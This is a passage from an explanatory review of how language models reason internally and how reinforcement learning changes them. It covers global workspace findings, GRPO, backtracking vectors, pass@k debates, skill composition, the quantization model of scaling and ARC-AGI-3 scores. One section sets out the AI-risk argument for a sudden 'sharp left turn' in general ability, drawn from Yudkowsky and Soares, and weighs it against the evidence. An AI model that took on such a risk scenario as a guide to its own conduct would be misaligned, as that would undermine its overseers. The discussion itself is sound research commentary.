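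Outside researchers accept the main finding but question some of its interpretation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Nanda reports that he replicated the core claims in Qwen 3.6 27B. He is less convinced by some of the finer claims about the workspace and suspects that some will not hold in other models. In the same collection, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note that activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself through feedback, which is largely absent in language models.

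A shared format is also limited because information moves only to later layers within a forward pass. In Sonnet 4.5, the workspace operates from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. If a fact is available only in the first third of the layers, the model can't use a result from the workspace to look it up. The same obstacle prevented Wang and colleagues' network from combining isolated facts.

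### What has changed since *Faith and Fate*

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) argues that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of them to patterns from training, without working through the whole structure. Chen and colleagues note that accuracy fell considerably when problems required deeper proofs.

The circuits explain some failures of this kind but don't support the broader claim. Wang and colleagues' two-step network fails completely on isolated facts, yet it performs the first step correctly and fails at the second because it lacks a stored fact. Its answers alone might suggest that it had memorized patterns. A model that succeeds on new combinations may still be unable to apply the rule to everything it knows.

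Newer models also do more in a single pass. GPT-NeoX-20B rarely solved problems with three numbers, but Gurnee and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 can answer "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" directly. The lens first ranks 21 highest, then 42 and finally 49, and patching confirmed that the model uses the values in this order. These intermediate results are good evidence of a multi-step procedure, although each step could still rely on narrow rules like those in Llama 3.

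This is one example with two intermediate results, so we can't infer from it how long a chain the model can complete without writing out the steps. Writing them out reduces the need for such chains. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest word directions from Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps hold results the model would otherwise have to keep in the workspace.

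## Reasoning training: new mechanisms or new use of old ones

A reasoning model writes out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens, before answering. Because each forward pass can build on what is already written, the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Developers make such models by further training an existing language model. Researchers disagree about whether this adds new mechanisms or mainly teaches the model to use the ones it already has.

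### How the training works

The main method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely.

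A common version, GRPO, compares each solution with the others for the same problem. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the formula as

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right solutions get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem.

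The individual steps aren't graded. But if solutions in which the model detects and corrects a mistake end in the right answer more often, training reinforces error correction along with everything else in those solutions.

Developers can also use distillation, which trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. These solutions may contain kinds of reasoning that the model being trained would never have produced itself.

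### A general procedure made of narrow steps

Column addition shows why writing matters. To add 478 and 356, a model can write one line per column:

| Column | Digits | Carry from the right | Sum | Write | Carry to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

When a model adds two numbers by writing out one column per line, each line needs one of only 200 facts (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry). The model could store these facts as narrow rules like those in Llama 3. The same facts are enough to add 50-digit numbers, which only take more lines, so the whole procedure is general even if the model does each step with a narrow rule.

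The model also needs to find the right digits, move one column to the left, bring the carry along and stop at the end. Mistakes also accumulate, so a model that gets each line right 99 percent of the time gets a 100-digit sum right only 37 percent of the time. If it also checks every line and repairs nine errors in ten without introducing new ones, it gets 90 percent of these sums right, even though its addition facts are no better than before.

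Models don't automatically learn to chain steps they can already perform. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of small algebra problems in which each part needs the result of the one before. If earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that practicing separate skills is not enough for a model to learn to combine them.

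Once a model has some practice in combining steps, it can extend the skill to longer problems and new arrangements. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that adding two-part problems to the training of an 8-billion-weight model raised its accuracy on three-part problems from 46 to 74 percent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model reused parts of calculations in arrangements it had not seen in training, though some arrangements remained difficult.

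### A backtracking signal in the base model

Reasoning models often backtrack, which means that they drop a line of reasoning and try another, typically after writing "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this behavior in a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. They collected solutions the distilled model had written and had GPT-4o mark the sentences that backtrack. They then calculated

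backtracking vector = average activation shortly before backtracking − overall average activation

"Shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens earlier, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. Ward and colleagues calculated one vector from the distilled model's activations and another from the base model's activations on the same texts. The two vectors pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.74, where 1 means the same direction).

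Adding either vector to layer 10 of the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither vector had this effect on the base model. The logit lens showed that the base model's vector doesn't directly make such words more likely, so it probably carries a more abstract signal that later layers turn into backtracking. Ward and colleagues don't identify the signal, but it could be something like doubt about the last step.

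The experiment supports both sides of the question, because the signal existed before reasoning training but the response to it did not. Training must therefore have changed how later layers use the signal. The evidence comes from one model, which learned by distillation, not reinforcement learning. The signal also appears in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so it is at most one part of the mechanism.

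### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could reproduce without changing the base model's weights. They used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they trained a vector that pushes the base model toward writing what the reasoning model would write.

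They then ran both models together. Where the two predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add, and the base model writes the token under its influence. The researchers measured

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

These are some of the results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

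| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
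| QwQ 32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Recovery averaged about 76 percent across three mathematics benchmarks for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 percent for the four distilled models, though the twelve results they list average about 8.5 percent. The comparison between the 32-billion-parameter models is the fairest, because all three started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar accuracy.

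The hybrids of the reinforcement-learning models received a vector at only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. In the 1.5B and 32B versions, choosing the type of vector at random cut recovery from about 77 percent to 20–28 percent. Replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrids perform worse than the base models. The base models can therefore do many of the necessary steps if something prompts them at the right moment.

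Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation also changes the mechanisms. But learning when to use them may require new abilities. The hybrid consults the complete reasoning model at every token, and a disagreement can show that the base model is about to make a mistake it may lack the ability to recognize. On MATH500, 40 to 50 percent of the gap between the base and reasoning models remained for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that low recovery for the distilled models could mean the vectors failed to capture mechanisms the base model does have.

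Some of the changes that reinforcement learning makes have little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked the same features across 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The changes were gradual and mostly affected about ten features in late layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, line breaks between steps and the markers around formulas.

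When Du and colleagues added these features to the original model, the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. They estimate that adding the features recovers about 80 percent of the overall gain. But another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30 to 40.8 percent, so short experiments may miss later improvements in reasoning.

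### Counting success in many attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, a base model should find them too, given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A problem that a model solves in 1 percent of attempts has a 1 percent chance of counting as solved under pass@1 but a 92 percent chance under pass@256.

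The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning doesn't produce new reasoning and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

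Wen and colleagues object that a base model may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if another language model judged both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

Lucky answers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. But their manual checks covered few problems, and Wen and colleagues rely on a language model to judge long solutions.

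*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) divides the gains of 20 trained models into three parts: finishing before the token limit, answering more reliably, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that at first only a trained model had solved. Only 3.5 percent of these cases held up after further attempts and a closer reading.

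In 26 cases where the trained model was right more often, the step that made the difference also occurred in the starting model's other attempts. In 17 of these cases, the starting model's wrong solutions included the step but didn't carry it through. The main limitation is that the comparison can't show what the first round of reasoning training adds, because all 20 models started from versions that already wrote out their reasoning at length.

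### Abilities the base model lacked

In the strongest counterexample, *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that sort robots by the colored tape they carry, in a language the researchers had invented. For one family of problems, the model never succeeded in 128 attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had no successes to reward. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. Success stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent. The trained model also solved all the withheld problems.

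Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but unlike the modular addition network, this model was still failing on its training problems when its success rate jumped. Nobody has examined its circuits, so it is unclear whether the model built a new algorithm or learned to combine steps it could already perform. The method's success rate stayed at zero on a harder family of problems.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model on six kinds of bouncing-ball simulation. Afterward it wrote correct programs for 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined them, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a qualitatively different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same failure on math problems that required new strategies, and only limited gains on those that combined skills.

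Teacher guidance can also extend what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near or beyond a model's limit, provides guidance on them and then applies reinforcement learning. The method improved pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, so the result resembles distillation more than independent discovery.

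These results show that reinforcement learning can go beyond a base model's practical abilities, but the clearest success required a specially designed sequence of rewards, so they don't show that it usually does.

### Checking and retrying as a general skill

Agents, models that act over several turns and see the results, offer another way to look for new abilities. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts increased. They then compared single actions by giving Qwen3-4B and its trained version the same situations in a programming task and a grid game:

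| | Programming | Grid game |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's next action is better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model's next action is better, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model completes the task after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model completes the task after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model's individual actions were no better on average, but it recovered from mistakes more often. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, as we would expect if much of the gain comes from recovering. This is good behavioral evidence that a model can become more capable while its individual steps stay the same or get slightly worse.

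Skill at checking and retrying could therefore raise performance on many tasks at once, even if the rules behind each step remain narrow. Yang found some transfer between subjects. The 20 models were trained mainly on mathematics, and nearly all the training sets whose contents are known had little or no physics. Sixteen of the 20 started from models that usually finished within the token limit, and all 16 became more reliable on physics. The average gain was only about 3 percentage points, and Yang doesn't attribute it to checking.

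More backtracking doesn't always help. In a small training run by Yang, the model used words such as "wait" and "actually" half as often after training, but its reliability stayed the same on problems it finished both before and after. To test directly whether error detection is general, researchers could locate the parts of a reasoning model that detect errors, disable them, and measure whether accuracy falls on mathematics, programming and unrelated tasks alike. None of these studies did this.

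The benefit also depends on whether the model can detect its mistakes. A failed test reveals an error in a program, and a second calculation can catch an occasional slip in a long sum. But if a model has learned the wrong answer to 7 + 5, it will make the same error when it repeats the sum.

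## Whether these mechanisms predict a sudden jump in general ability

If error checking turns out to be one mechanism that serves many tasks, improving it could raise performance on all of them together. Some writers on AI risk expect a much larger change of this kind, in which a system becomes highly capable in almost every field within a short time. Their argument combines four claims:

- General ability depends on a compact mechanism, not on a large number of unrelated special-purpose ones.
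- Training can find this mechanism without anyone designing it.
- A system that has the mechanism gets better at many tasks at once, including tasks it never trained on.
- The improvement comes quickly compared with the training that led up to it.

### The compact core

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He writes that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work, and why general intelligence exists instead of many separate solutions to separate problems.

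He expects training to find this structure because false beliefs lead to wrong predictions, and gradient descent adjusts whatever produced those predictions. A poor way of forming beliefs also leads to wrong predictions, so gradient descent adjusts that too. Whatever the task, these corrections push the system toward the same small set of answers about what the environment is like and how to find out more about it.

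In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares calls the expected change a "sharp left turn". He compares good reasoning to arithmetic, where a few simple laws underlie countless facts about adding and dividing bags of apples. Different training tasks would likewise teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately, so systems trained in many different ways would develop the same general ability. He adds that the turn doesn't require an AI to redesign itself.

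Both writers rely on human evolution as their main evidence. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that people's abilities gave them access to all the sciences at once, although evolution never selected anyone for skill at astrophysics. Soares points out that humans, with their machines, far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity, a sharp break from the trends that natural selection had produced until then.

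The human case is good evidence that one set of abilities can serve many fields, but it is only one case, and the evidence it gives about speed is less clear. Yudkowsky puts farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and most technology came later. That rise was fast compared with natural selection, but the ability evidently existed long before most of its results, which also required knowledge built up over generations. Soares mentions the objection that culture made the difference, but chooses not to argue it further.

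The 2023 article also cites the Go program AlphaGo and its successors, which within a year went from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to being unbeatable by the best. This shows that a program can pass through the human range quickly on one task, but not that many tasks improve together.

In a comment on Soares's post, a reader asks why an AI should acquire coherent goals at about the same time as superhuman scientific ability. The reader offers an analogy from physics. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, but learning to harness huge amounts of energy didn't enable people to create huge amounts of matter, because the conversion takes far too much energy. The objection also applies to inferring a sudden jump from a compact core, since a common structure behind many skills doesn't determine how much more training each skill needs.

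### Why others expect heuristics throughout

The opposing view is that a language model consists entirely of heuristics, and that apparent general reasoning is many heuristics working in sequence. One version compares the model to an enormous lookup table that stores small circuits instead of answers. Each circuit can perform only a few steps, but other circuits can use its output. On this view, more training adds more circuits, so models should become excellent at some tasks while staying poor at others, and there is little reason to expect a sudden jump across all of them.

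Supporters of this view argue that gradient descent favors narrow rules more than natural selection does. A random mutation spreads if its carriers do better over their whole lives, so a mutation that helps in many situations has a large advantage. Gradient descent calculates which small changes to the weights would help with the current examples, so it may favor local fixes over a general procedure that would help later. But natural selection has mostly produced animals with fairly narrow abilities, and in models trained on modular addition, gradient descent found a general method by small steps, with some help from weight decay.

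The main weakness of the bag-of-heuristics view is that it can explain almost anything. If the bag is large enough, any computation, including a general algorithm, can count as a set of heuristics. To make predictions, the theory needs limits, such as a cap on how many other heuristics each one can depend on.

GPT-4's performance on shift ciphers shows how hard it can be to tell a general algorithm from a set of heuristics. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. GPT-4 is unusually good at decoding shifts of 13, the most common kind, as we would expect if it had memorized rules for them. But it also does better on small shifts than on large ones, which suggests that it moves through the alphabet one letter at a time and sometimes makes mistakes. A supporter of the heuristics view can reply that "move one letter back" is itself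 a heuristic, and that the model can chain only a limited number of them.

The modular addition network uses a general method with only one layer. Proponents of the opposing view also tend to overlook this possibility by treating shallow circuits as narrow. Even if every forward pass consisted entirely of heuristics, a model that writes out its intermediate steps could improve at many tasks at once by learning to chain those heuristics better.

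The narrow rules Llama 3 uses for arithmetic also don't rule out a general mechanism elsewhere in the model. Llama 3 has induction heads, for example, which work on any token. The core that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is for working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves, and a model can answer "226 − 68 =" without doing that.

### A mixture of mechanisms

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes language models as a "motley mix" of memorized text, shallow shortcuts and compact general circuits that run in parallel. It compares the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

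In a 2025 experiment, Merullo and colleagues estimated how much a model's average loss rises when particular weights change slightly. Weights that many inputs use have a large effect on this average, while rarely used weights have almost none. Removing the parts of the model with little effect on the average suppressed recitation of memorized text and answers to factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a text supplied in the prompt.

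This supports the claim that widely used and narrow mechanisms coexist and are partly separable. It doesn't show that the widely used weights form a single core, because they could belong to hundreds of different mechanisms that are each used on many inputs.

Beckmann and Queloz also describe how other mechanisms can outweigh a general one. Researchers have found a circuit that processes the logical form of syllogisms correctly, whatever they are about. But other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits.

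If training shifted the balance toward the formal circuit, a model could suddenly get many implausible syllogisms right without learning any new logic. The jump in modular addition came from a shift of this kind. But a language model has many such balances, and they might not all shift at the same time.

### How many sudden gains make a smooth curve

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as they get larger and train on more data, while particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an explanation for both. They assume that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of tokens on which skill number k helps follows a power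 law:

share(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant that determines how quickly the skills become rarer. Suppose each skill lowers the loss from b to a on the tokens where it helps, and each token needs only one skill. After the model has learned the first n skills, its average loss is approximately

loss(n) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, so the loss also falls as a power law in model size. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the number of skills it can learn from D examples grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), so the loss falls as a power law in the amount of data too, but more slowly.

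For example, suppose α is 1 and each skill reduces the loss from 2 bits to 0. The most useful skill then helps on 61 percent of tokens, the second on 15 percent and the third on 7 percent.

| Skills learned | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (bits) | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Each skill appears all at once, but after the first ten, no single skill lowers the average loss by more than about 0.01 bits, so the loss curve appears to fall steadily.

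Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones, and some subtasks occur far more often than others. The average loss followed a power law, while individual subtasks went from unsolved to solved at roughly a certain network size or amount of data.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens drops sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it falls over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens need several skills, though they acknowledge that a truly gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

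The researchers then sorted 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, by comparing how each prediction's loss depended on the weights. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the theory predicts from Pythia's loss curve. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is not a strict test of it.

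*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this model to derive a scaling law for training repeatedly on the same text, assuming that repetition doesn't supply new rare skills.

### What changes when skills share a part

Michaud and colleagues treat the skills as independent, but they note that a hierarchy in which some skills depend on others might be more realistic. In the example above, suppose that skills 11 to 20 all need the same part, such as a mechanism for keeping track of who is speaking. If the model already has everything else they need, it gains all ten skills when it learns this part. The loss falls from 0.12 to 0.06 at once, and the score on a test of only these ten skills rises from 0 to 100 percent. Even so, the drop is small for an average loss that started at 2 bits.

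The model may also learn the shared part long before the other parts the ten skills need. Together, the ten skills help on about 2.8 percent of tokens, more than the fifth skill does alone, so if the model learns the most useful things first, it should learn their shared part about fifth. The skills would then appear one at a time, as the model learns the remaining parts of each.

However, usefulness doesn't always determine the order in which a model learns things. Training does little to develop a part on its own if it helps only in combination with others. The long plateau before induction heads form is an example. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. The two models predict different rates of improvement during training, and the paper finds that the Domino model's prediction is closer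 to published scaling results in some cases. It doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

A broad jump therefore requires that many skills lack the same part, that everything else they need is already in place, and that the missing part develops quickly. Repairing four attention heads in GPT-2 Medium showed how much one missing connection can limit performance, but only on a single task.

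Sudden changes in real training runs have so far been narrower than a jump in general ability. For example, induction heads form abruptly, but abilities other than copying do not improve as abruptly.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. As Michaud and colleagues note, Schaeffer and colleagues suggested this explanation in 2023 for many reported cases of sudden ability. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors at different tokens are independent, steady progress on single tokens gives these scores:

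| Accuracy per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

The values in the bottom row barely change for a long time and then rise rapidly, even though the underlying skill, shown in the top row, improves at a constant rate.

A rapid rise produced by all-or-nothing scoring can have real consequences even though no new mechanism has appeared. If a ten-digit account number is useless with one wrong digit, for example, the bottom row measures what matters to the user. But all-or-nothing scoring can't explain sudden drops in the loss on a single token, where partial progress counts. The bump in the loss curve when induction heads form reflects a real change in the network. Researchers therefore have to check both how the metric scores partial progress and what happens inside the model.

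The scoring of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar visual games, is a current example. Players receive no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for a completed level as

level score = (actions the human baseline needed / actions the AI needed)²

An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores 1 percent. One that needs five times as many scores 4 percent, and one that needs 1.25 times as many scores 64 percent. The score is the square of efficiency, so doubling a low efficiency quadruples the score. The total for a game also depends on how many levels the AI completes, and *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the benchmark, notes that later levels count for more. The square root of a system's overall score therefore doesn't give its efficiency.

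### Two records of recent progress

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the best score was about 0.5 percent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's new model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

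The index's steady rise doesn't show that models improve by adding narrow rules, because a shared mechanism that improves gradually would also produce it. An index built from many benchmarks also averages over sudden gains, much as the loss does in the quantization model. And 15 points on the index don't correspond to a fixed change in skills or circuits.

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss. ARC Prize tested Astra on games that aren't public and reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from the "fluid" ability to discover a new principle while solving a problem. They cite the ARC benchmarks as evidence that language models usually struggle with fluid ability. Astra's result makes that assessment outdated, at least for games of this kind.

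The software around the model also had a large effect on the score. The 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. With a setup that also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, the same model scored 99.9 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in this setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the standard setup at maximum effort. The model's weights were the same in both setups, so a large gain on this benchmark doesn't require any new mechanism in the network.

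ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned the games' unfamiliar environments into compact sets of logical rules, which it recorded in its own shorthand. This looks like one procedure for learning many games, as the compact-core argument would predict. But the rules are part of the model's output, and a model could produce each of them with narrow heuristics, just as it can add long numbers using memorized facts about single digits. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to find the mechanism inside the model, follow it through training and check whether performance on many different tasks rose as it formed.

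The record so far doesn't refute the compact-core argument either, because its proponents expect the jump at a level of ability that systems may not have reached. Soares writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He doesn't specify the thresholds, and he concedes that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects.
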